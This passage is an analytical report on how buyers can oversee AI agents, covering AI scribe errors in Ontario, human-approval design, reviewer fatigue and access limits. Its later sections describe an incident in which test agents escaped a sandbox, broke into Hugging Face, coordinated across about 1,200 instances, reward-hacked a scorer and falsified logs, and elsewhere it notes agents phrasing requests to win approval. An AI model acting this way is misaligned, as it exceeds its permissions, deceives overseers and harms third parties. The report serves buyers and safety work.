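A hospital can learn a lot about a product by testing it on its own patients' data, but many don't. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals. Of those that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in a health system were more likely to test. The survey predates most AI agents, and an agent is harder to test than a model that outputs a risk score, so hospitals may be less able to vet agents than these figures suggest.

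Ontario provides a more detailed example, and a more worrying one. Its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, invited bids from scribe vendors and approved 20 of them, from which healthcare providers could then buy. It gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General later reviewed their comments and found errors from all 20 approved vendors:

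- Twelve vendors' scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations.

These figures count vendors with at least one such error, so they don't measure how often a scribe gets a drug wrong in normal use. The test was also small, with only two recordings. But a product that fails in one of two simple consultations deserves more testing before a doctor uses it with patients.

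Supply Ontario approved the vendors anyway because its scoring gave accuracy little weight. Accurate notes were worth 20 of the 530 available points, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159. Bidders needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any one criterion. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls, lost only 93 points, and still passed.

The buyer found the errors in its test, but they hardly counted against the vendors. A minimum accuracy score would have changed this without new technology, and the Auditor General recommended that Supply Ontario set minimum scores in future.

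The test was also easy to game. Vendors generated the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. A vendor could have run each recording ten times and submitted the best note, and the evaluators couldn't have told. Supply Ontario was similarly trusting about security. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and Supply Ontario accepted their word that they stored and processed data in Canada.

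Observers disagree about how much the errors matter. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers them a manageable risk as long as purchasers are disciplined and people review the notes. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (Healthy Debate, 2026), written by doctors who use scribes, argues that the reliance on vendors' unverified claims was the more important finding. Ontario did not reliably meet either of the institute's conditions. Its purchasing was undisciplined, and although guidelines told doctors to review the notes, the scribes weren't required to make doctors confirm that they had.

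### One wrong drug, followed through the checks

The AI scribe that wrote "metformin" instead of "metoprolol" would have to meet most of these demands before a hospital adopted it. The table shows which demands could catch the error and what other purposes each serves.

| Demand | Would it catch the wrong drug? | Errors it is better at catching |
|---|---|---|
| Business associate agreement | No | A vendor using recordings for its own purposes |
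| Access controls | No | The scribe opening another patient's file |
| Audit log | No, but it could help trace the error later | Unexplained access or changes to records |
| Model card | No, though it might warn of mistakes with drug names | Use on patients the vendor never tested it for |
| Local testing | Only if the test includes similar drug names | Frequent errors, or poor results with local accents |
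| Doctor's review | Yes, if the doctor notices | Invented findings and test orders |
| Regular audit of notes | Perhaps, after the patient has left | A decline in accuracy after a model update |

The doctor's review is the only check on every note before anyone relies on it, and it works better for some errors than others. A doctor may spot an unfamiliar drug name on the page, but has to remember the conversation to notice that the scribe left out a remark about low mood. Doctors may also come to trust a scribe that is usually right and read its notes less closely.

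If the doctor misses the error, it can reach the insurer. Suppose the hospital's prior-authorisation agent later asks the insurer to approve a heart scan and attaches the note. The insurer's agent finds a diabetes drug but no diagnosis of diabetes, and no record of the blood pressure treatment that the insurer wants patients to try first, so it recommends refusal. The patient doesn't get the scan, even though both agents followed their instructions.

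The insurer has less reason than the hospital to look for this kind of mistake, because a wrongful refusal may save it money unless the patient appeals. An insurer that judged agents by their effect on spending could even prefer one that refuses too often. Some governments have therefore regulated these decisions. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a licensed clinician, rather than an AI tool, to make decisions that deny care as medically unnecessary.

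### Patients' harm and banks' losses

A bank loses the money if its agent makes an unauthorised refund, and can usually repay a customer the agent wrongly charges. In healthcare the patient suffers the worst of the harm, and a hospital can't always undo the effects of a wrong drug or a late diagnosis. The hospital may have to pay compensation, and NHS England warns that NHS organisations can remain liable for a supplier's product because they can't delegate their duty of care to patients. But a claim requires somebody to connect the injury to the note, perhaps years later.

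OCC examiners also question banks more directly about their agents, while American hospitals have no single inspector with that job. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces HIPAA, which concerns data. The Food and Drug Administration regulates AI products that count as medical devices, and the Joint Commission's AI certification is optional. England comes closer to having such an inspector, because its Care Quality Commission may look at whether a hospital deployed a technology safely, trained its staff and set up a way to report incidents.

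In healthcare, a qualified professional who took part in the conversation reads the AI's output, a safeguard that a bank's customer-service agent usually lacks. However, the bank can check its agent's refunds against its payment records long afterward. A hospital can check an AI scribe's note this way only if it has kept the recording, which its privacy officer may want deleted as soon as possible.

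## Does requiring human approval make an agent safer?

Buyers ask for human approval because it can stop mistakes that other controls allow. For example, a bank that lets its agent issue refunds can't block it from the payment system entirely, so the bank needs another way to stop a refund to the wrong customer. An employee could catch the mistake by reading each request before approving it. But an employee could also approve a hundred requests in a row without reading them, and the bank could still truthfully say that a person approved every refund.

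### Three designs

Suppose the bank's customer-service agent can now propose refunds and changes to customers' contact details. The bank could require an employee to approve every action, but the agent can produce requests faster than the employee can read them.

An agent can be set up to need human approval only for actions above a certain level of risk. It might correct a postcode by itself but need a person's consent to issue a refund over $100 or to send security codes to a new phone number. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

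An approval threshold based on money is easier to write into a contract than one based on risk, because people disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a language model judged 125 actions by coding agents while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. It judged 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. A model is an imperfect substitute for an employee, but a bank's fraud team and its sales staff could easily differ as much.

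Under supervision with power to stop, the agent acts without waiting for approval, but an employee watches and can interrupt it. This suits long tasks of small, reversible steps, such as sorting a backlog of complaints. It works poorly for payments that clear before the employee has read about them, and it requires a working stop control.

An approval step can let a person change the details of a proposed action before it goes ahead, as well as approve or reject it. The Singapore Consensus describes an Amazon service that offers this option. With it, the bank's employee could reduce an excessive refund instead of refusing it.

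### What a reviewer needs

Much of the argument against relying on human approval comes from Green (2021). *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* surveyed 41 policy documents on algorithms such as those that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

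Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who accepts every output. Discretion helps only if people know when to disagree with the algorithm, and they often don't. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges overruled algorithms, but frequently to detain people the algorithms had recommended releasing. None of the policies that called for meaningful input defined it.

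Green also argued that policies requiring human oversight can do harm, because a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and gives the vendor and the agency someone to blame when it fails. He would instead require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that the proposed oversight works.

Green's evidence is mostly about predictions, which can be harder to check than an agent's request. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend the way an employee can look up whether a customer paid a fee twice. Green also cites an exception: child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So people can catch mistakes in some circumstances, and a buyer should want to know which ones.

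The reviewer first needs to know what will happen if she says yes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. It might show a command that runs a script, but not what the script would do to the user's files. A bank's approval screen could have the same fault if it showed only "Update customer record?" instead of the old phone number, the new one and the customer's message requesting the change.

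A human approver also needs enough time to read what she is given and enough competence to recognise a mistake. Experience helps, but it doesn't prevent errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

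Reviewers can also lose competence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies an old observation about automation to agents: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at the work she must take over when it fails. An employee who has approved refunds for two years without handling one herself may no longer notice an odd one. The paper recommends that organisations rotate reviewers, preserve their skills and train them to recognise fatigue.

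Authority means she can refuse a request without asking her manager, and that her refusal stops the action. OCC examiners may look for this too, since Steptoe notes that their framework covers whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Finally, she needs a reason to refuse. If the bank judges her by the number of requests she clears, checking carefully works against her, and she usually faces no consequences for a careless approval.

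### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Trials with doctors are a good test of whether professionals catch AI mistakes, because researchers can plant errors and measure the effects. The doctors in these trials review advice rather than approve actions, but they face the same temptation to accept what the system proposes, which researchers call automation bias.

A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical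 adjustment.

The average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the misled doctors also received unaltered advice on three cases. Some doctors also never saw the errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial was small and its patients were fictitious, but it still gives buyers reason to doubt that a training course will make reviewers reliable.

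Giving reviewers better information may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. If the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor sees a wrong recommendation marked green.

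There is also some evidence that doctors keep their independence in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying what the chatbot wrote. But this result doesn't show how many errors the doctors would have caught, because we would also expect similar notes if the chatbot made few errors.

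### Programmers who approve all day

The doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, while a person who approves an agent's actions may face hundreds of requests in a day. The best data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, which until August 2026 asked users for permission by default before running most commands.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were acceptable. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. They may think harder about a plan, which they can read and compare with what they wanted, than about a command that follows dozens of others.

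Anthropic also reports a more direct test of attention. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

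Anthropic has an interest in these results, which it published while announcing that the checker would replace most prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files were at risk. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Even so, 13.6% is a very low catch rate for a command chosen to look dangerous, and a real user would have to catch several times as many such commands to match the checker.

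Its data from actual use is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

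Many users avoid approval prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the reports involved users who had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

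The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That interpretation is plausible, and the finding is the best evidence here for supervision by someone who can stop the agent. But people mostly interrupted for reasons other than danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user who stops an agent because it misunderstood the task may still overlook a harmful command.

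### Four hundred requests a day

Harmful requests are usually rare, which makes them harder to catch and the choice of design more important. In an invented example, the bank's reviewer sees 400 requests a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and she catches half of the harmful ones. Over 250 working days, she sees 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and lets 50 of those through.

In an eight-hour day she has 72 seconds for each request, and a harmful one arrives only every two or three days. A 50% catch rate is therefore optimistic. If she did only as well as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, she would approve about 95 of the 100 harmful requests.

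Now suppose the bank sends her only the 20 riskiest requests each day. The filter that selects them will miss some harmful ones, which then take effect without review. If it finds 90% of the harmful requests, she sees 90 of them a year among 5,000 requests, or one in 56. With up to 24 minutes for each request, she might catch 80% of the harmful ones she sees. The table shows how much the outcome depends on these two rates.

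| What the reviewer sees | Share of harmful requests sent to her | Share of those she catches | Harmful actions that pass in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 requests a day | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 20 requests a day | 90% | 80% | 28 |
| 20 requests a day, but she is no more careful | 90% | 50% | 55 |
| 20 requests a day from a worse filter | 60% | 80% | 52 |

If the filter sends her a share *f* of the harmful requests and she catches a share *c* of those, the bank stops a share *f* × *c* of all harmful requests. The threshold improves safety only if *f* × *c* is higher than the share she caught when she reviewed every request, which here is 50%. For that to happen, she has to use the time saved by reviewing fewer requests to check each one more carefully, and the filter has to send her most of the harmful ones.

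Turan explored the same trade-off in a simulation. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a limit, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a limit of 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked all 125 requests, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked 64% of them. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody fitted the curve to data from real people. But if real reviewers tire at a similar rate, a contract that requires approval of every action could make an agent less safe than one that requires approval of only some.

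The bank could require approval for any action it can't undo. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which would be about three of the 400 requests. The bank's share would probably be higher, because nearly half of that data came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. A customer-service agent writes to customers all day, and Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. The bank would have to choose which messages need approval, such as those that promise money.

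### What the reviewer costs

Human oversight is expensive compared with running the agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, while language model usage fees make up 20 to 25%. These are the consultancy's own estimates, and they exclude fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

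If these cost estimates are roughly right, they explain why buyers who ask for approval soon want less of it. Suppose a conversation has $1 of variable costs, of which 72 cents pays for oversight and 23 cents for the model. Halving the oversight saves 36 cents, while halving the price of the model saves less than 12, so a manager who needs to cut costs will look to reduce oversight first. McKinsey itself advises companies to simplify reviews and require them for fewer exceptions. It expects risk and functional experts to review only 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers.

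Whether review is worth the money depends on how much the mistakes it prevents would have cost. If the reviewer in the example earns $60,000 a year and stops 50 harmful actions, the bank pays $1,200 for each. That is far too much to prevent a mistaken $35 refund, but worth paying to prevent a change of phone number that lets a thief empty an account. With the threshold, she might review 20 requests a day for five minutes each, which would take about a fifth of her time. The bank would then pay about $170 for each of the 72 harmful actions she stops, and could give her other work for the rest of the day. So the safer design can also be cheaper if the filter is good.

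### Why a reviewer who rarely refuses may still be useful

An executive at the database company MongoDB argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that an approval checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene.

Requiring human approval can make an agent safer partly by deterring misuse. A dishonest employee who wants the agent to send refunds to a friend might give up if a colleague will see the request, even if that colleague misses most problems, because a 5% chance of losing one's job is a serious deterrent. The agent has no job to lose, so approval mainly deters the people who use it. It may not deter outside attackers either. The Singapore Consensus reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out, or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

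Approval also assigns responsibility and creates a record. If a customer complains about a refund, the bank can find out who accepted it, when, and what the screen showed. This helps the bank investigate a mistake and correct others like it. But Green's warning applies if the approver had 72 seconds and an uninformative prompt. The record then mostly identifies somebody to blame, and the bank may leave the prompt unchanged.

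Careless approvals can cause further harm if a developer uses them to train later models, a feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. A reviewer who accepts an unauthorised refund without reading the request has in effect labelled it as good behaviour. That record is worse than none, because the next model may learn from it to propose more such refunds.

### What an approval clause rewards

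A typical clause might read, "A person must approve every refund above $100." To comply, the vendor has to build an approval feature that pauses the agent, shows an employee two buttons and records which one they press. The bank can check this in an afternoon, and a vendor without the feature may lose the sale, which makes the feature "priced" as this report defines the term.

The clause doesn't reward the vendor for helping reviewers catch errors. The reviewers are the bank's own employees, so when one of them approves a harmful refund, the vendor can reply that its product worked as agreed. If the vendor spent a year designing a clearer review screen and doubled the number of mistakes reviewers caught, it would satisfy the clause no better than before.

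Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, propose requirements that public bodies can set when they buy AI systems. They warn that without explicit requirements, a vendor may supply oversight that is "technically present but practically unusable". Their requirements cover five subjects: explanations, human control, the user's competence and mental workload, traceable records, and predictable behaviour when the system changes.

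A buyer can turn each of these into three kinds of contract term. Mandatory requirements set a minimum, such as a way to override every recommendation. Evaluation criteria give higher scores to better designs. Acceptance conditions say what the product must do in tests with representative users before deployment. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better purchases. One of its examples is that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. That would still reward only the presence of a feature.

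The acceptance conditions are more promising. The bank could have its own staff work through a normal day's requests, with 20 harmful ones mixed in, and require that they catch at least 15. The vendor would then have a financial reason to improve the screen and the filter. The vendor could fairly object that the result also depends on the bank's employees, so the bank might have the same staff test each bidder's product and compare the results. The bank would also need to repeat the test after a few months of use, when the reviewers are no longer taking extra care.

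The clause also doesn't require the agent to describe its proposed action accurately. Suppose the agent asks to "refund a duplicate fee" when the customer paid the fee only once. The agent may have misread the account, or it may have learned that requests with this wording get approved. In either case, the employee approves the refund because the description sounds reasonable.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic gives its automated checker the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but withholds the agent's commentary because the agent might use it to talk the checker into a bad decision. A human reviewer often has little besides that commentary to go on.

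A bank can make reviewers less dependent on the agent's summary by requiring the approval screen to take its facts from the account records. It can also compare a few hundred of the agent's descriptions with what the actions did, and make contract renewal depend on the error rate. Without such a check, a vendor whose agent describes its actions accurately earns no more than a competitor whose agent writes whatever gets approved. The competitor's agent may even look more efficient, because reviewers reject its requests less often.

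## What do access limits protect against?

An access limit applies no matter how the agent describes an action, whereas a reviewer may approve a harmful action because the description is reassuring. If a hospital's purchasing agent has no way to change a supplier's bank details, a thief who tricks it into trying gains nothing, however plausible the request sounds.

Buyers usually ask for such limits as "least privilege", the principle that an agent gets only the access its task needs. Security teams have long applied this principle to employees and ordinary software. It is harder to apply to agents because they choose their own steps, so nobody can list in advance everything they will try to do.

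### Six limits on a purchasing agent

A hospital might use an agent to restock gloves, syringes and dressings. The agent reads stock levels, searches suppliers' catalogues, compares quotes and sends purchase orders. The procurement manager could get it running in five minutes by letting it use her own login.

The hospital should give the agent a separate identity instead. With the manager's login, the agent could also approve invoices and add suppliers, as she can, and the records would show its actions under her name. Banks face the same problem when customers give their passwords to AI assistants. National Law Review explains that an agent that logs in this way has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reported in June 2025 that some banks had given their own agents separate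 company logins, and that two kinds of agent at BNY lacked broad access to company-wide information.

The agent's account needs credentials, which are the passwords or digital keys that prove its identity. A short-lived credential might expire after an hour, so a leaked copy soon stops working. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* recommends short-lived credentials where possible. They protect against thieves more than against the agent, which can normally get a new credential when it has work to do.

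The hospital then lists the tools the agent may use and the recipients it may contact. The agent can read stock levels and create purchase orders, but it can't edit supplier records. It can send orders only to approved suppliers and emails only to addresses the hospital already holds. The hospital needs both lists because a normally harmless tool can do damage when the agent uses it with the wrong recipient. For example, the agent could use the email tool it needs for requesting quotes to send the hospital's contract prices to a stranger, which would be a serious breach.

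A spending limit on each order doesn't cap the total. If orders above €5,000 need a person's approval, an agent can place three orders of €4,000 without asking anyone. It may not be trying to evade the rule, since the catalogue might list the items separately. The hospital therefore also needs a daily limit, say €20,000. A time limit ends the agent's session after perhaps an hour, so that an agent stuck on a problem doesn't try increasingly strange solutions all night.

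Isolation keeps the agent away from systems where a failure would be much worse than a bad purchase, such as patient records or the software that runs infusion pumps. The hospital should also separate ordering from payment. If a different system pays suppliers only after staff confirm that the gloves arrived, an order for goods that don't exist won't lead to a payment.

Finally, the hospital needs a way to shut the agent down that cancels its credentials, stops its scheduled tasks and holds any orders that suppliers haven't yet accepted. Closing the agent's window may not be enough, because scheduled tasks may start again at midnight. Staff also need to know how to order gloves without the agent, or they will hesitate to shut it down when they should.

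### What software can check in advance

A hospital could write "buy only from approved suppliers" in the agent's instructions, but the model might misread or ignore them. A separate program between the agent and the purchasing system is safer. It looks up the supplier's number before each order goes out and blocks the order if the number isn't on the approved list.

Some rules suit enforcement by software much better than others. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, considers a purchasing agent much like the hospital's. Software can enforce a rule well if it can check the relevant facts before the agent acts and the rule requires little judgement. Enforcement is most worthwhile when the harm would be hard to undo. The table shows Koch's ratings for five rules, with a reason for each.

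| Rule | Can software enforce it in advance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | High | The supplier is either on the list or not |
| Orders above €5,000 need human approval | High | The amount is known before the order goes out |
| The agent uses only the systems its task needs | High to medium | Permissions are easy to check, but somebody has to decide what the task needs |
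| Every change can be traced and replayed | Medium to high | Software can record each step, but people judge the record later |
| The ranking of suppliers is fair and open to challenge | Low | People disagree about what is fair |

Access limits can't enforce the last rule, which requires a fair choice. Suppose the agent compares three approved glove suppliers and picks the most expensive because the praise in that supplier's catalogue sways the model. The order is for €3,000, the supplier is on the list, and the agent used only its permitted tools, so the order passes every check. An auditor might notice a pattern of such orders after a year. The hospital could replace "fair" with a rule that software can enforce, such as "always choose the cheapest", but then it would get the cheapest gloves rather than a fair choice.

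*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) turns this reasoning into four questions. Can software observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough to apply automatically? Can the software intervene in time without defeating the purpose of the task? Will the records later show whether the agent followed the rule? If any of the first three answers is no but the fourth is yes, an audit is the better control.

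Even a suitable rule can fail. Koch and Wellbrock describe an agent that relies on an out-of-date supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a company that is no longer approved. In another case, the agent pauses for approval but doesn't record who gave it or what they were looking at. In a third, the rule blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one needed for a legitimate emergency purchase. The hospital might discover this fault during an outbreak, when no approved supplier has gloves. Staff would probably buy them with a credit card, where none of the limits apply. The hospital therefore needs an emergency route with human approval.

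Neither paper tests these ideas on working agents. Both cite an experiment with a system called ToolSafe, in which checking each step reduced harmful tool use by 65% on average when attackers tried to mislead the agent. That is a large improvement, but about a third of the harmful actions remained. Koch argues that such checks usually can't make an agent safe if it starts with broad access, so the hospital should remove unnecessary tools before it writes rules about the others.

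### One limit, several causes

A spending limit works without anyone knowing why the agent tried to overspend. Here are three reasons why the hospital's agent might order far too many gloves:

- It misreads "100 boxes" as "100 cartons".
- A dishonest supplier hides an instruction to order more in a catalogue page, which is a prompt injection.
- Its developer trained it to avoid shortages, and it has learned to hoard.

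The third is a misaligned aim, since the agent pursues something other than what the hospital wants. Better reading would fix the first problem but not the others, and a filter for hidden instructions would catch only the second. The daily limit of €20,000 applies to all three. If staff check spending every five working days, the agent can commit at most €100,000 before somebody looks:

maximum exposure = daily limit × days between checks

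The hospital can halve that figure by halving either number, without understanding the model. This is a major advantage when even the model's developer may struggle to explain a particular action. However, a limit in euros doesn't prevent harms that require no spending, such as leaking contract prices. The hospital needs the list of permitted recipients to guard against those.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

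In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went far beyond the limits OpenAI had set for them during a test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and OpenAI's other systems, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. An unreleased research model took most of the actions that exceeded those limits, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

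According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got past the barriers and reached the internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. No human directed them to do any of this.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. In the transcripts, some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

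The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. This is reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. The two reports differ slightly. OpenAI emphasises the agents' search for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so their figures are approximate.

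Many of the agents had tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents that drove the incident also used exceptionally high reasoning effort. A limit on time or effort might therefore have helped, but nobody has tested whether it would have prevented the attack.

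Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, but it still had a large clean-up to do. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes replacing credentials, hiring outside specialists and reporting the intrusion to the police. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, partly because it couldn't always tell malicious code from harmless code left over from the test.

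OpenAI used 3 million hours of computing time on specialised chips to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that's costing OpenAI*, values this time at $4 million to $15 million based on three experts' estimates, though OpenAI may have diverted the computing power from research rather than paid extra for it. OpenAI also paused some training and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to commit another $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

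### Why nobody stopped them sooner

OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. It then fixed the known weaknesses, stopped giving new agents the same shared credential, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 22 days after the first alert and six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face.

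The staff on call could stop the agents but had no clear reason to. Another team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't grasp the importance of this. OpenAI has since changed the default for the most severe alerts, so staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company eventually wants systems that shut agents down without waiting for a person.

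A hospital could adopt the same rule for its purchasing agent with little disruption, since a day without automated glove orders rarely causes serious problems. The rule would be harder to justify for an agent that patients depend on. In either case, the other limits matter while staff decide what to do, because an agent with a daily spending limit can do much less damage in those 30 minutes than one without.

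### How American banks responded

In October 2026, several large banks restricted customers' use of outside AI agents. JPMorgan, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let these agents log in as the customer, while Wells Fargo changed its terms to put the risk on customers who use them. The banks' concerns include agents that exceed spending limits, change who receives a payment or follow planted instructions, according to National Law Review.

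The banks still allow some outside software to read account information through approved connections. Schwab plans its own connections, which would let agents check balances but not move money, according to International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. The connections would use a common technical standard, but Schwab has to make them read-only itself because the standard doesn't. A buyer should therefore ask what an agent's connection permits rather than which standard it uses.

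Banks also have a financial motive for restricting agents. An agent that manages a customer's savings might move them to an account that pays more interest, which by one estimate could cost banks $47 billion a year. A bank could therefore want to block even an agent that behaves perfectly. This makes the October restrictions weak evidence about how dangerous agents are, though borrowed passwords do create a security problem.

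On 23 November, Reuters reported that American banks were also responding with tighter credentials, isolation, time limits, protected records and tested shutdown procedures. These measures fit the July incident well, because the agents used credentials that other people had left exposed online, kept working on impossible tasks for days and tampered with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An agent shouldn't be able to edit the log the bank will use to investigate it, whoever keeps that log.

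Testing the shutdown is the most useful item on the list, because a bank may otherwise learn during an emergency that its shutdown doesn't work. The Hugging Face intrusion took place over a weekend, so the bank could run a drill on a Saturday night, when fewer people are at work, and measure how long staff take to stop the agent and whether any payments go through afterwards.

### The same access, different behaviour

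Access limits are among the best requirements a buyer can set because they reduce harm from mistakes, attacks and misaligned aims alike, and a tester can check them without trusting the vendor. OpenAI still considers least privilege vital after the incident, but warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

But these limits don't change what the agent is inclined to do. Some of OpenAI's agents found the message board and refused to take part, and one reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical". They had much the same access as the agents that joined in. By OpenAI's own measurement, the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This suggests that an ordinary business agent is much less likely to behave this way. It also shows how much behaviour can vary for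 reasons other than access.

The hospital's agent needs some access to be useful, and within its limits it can still favour one supplier or give a misleading reason for an order. A strict limit may also make the hospital less willing to pay for scope adherence, because the limit caps the losses a badly behaved agent can cause.

The hospital can use its limits to learn about the agent's behaviour. If the agent tried 40 times last month to order from unapproved suppliers, either the list of approved suppliers is out of date or the agent doesn't respect it. The hospital will notice either problem only if someone reads the record of blocked attempts.

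The hospital can also avoid giving the agent a reason to test its access limits. An agent told never to let the gloves run out has an impossible task when no approved supplier has any. It should be able to report the problem and stop without the hospital counting this as a failure. OpenAI says it is now training its models to report such problems and stop, and to stay within their original task and permissions even when they find exposed credentials.

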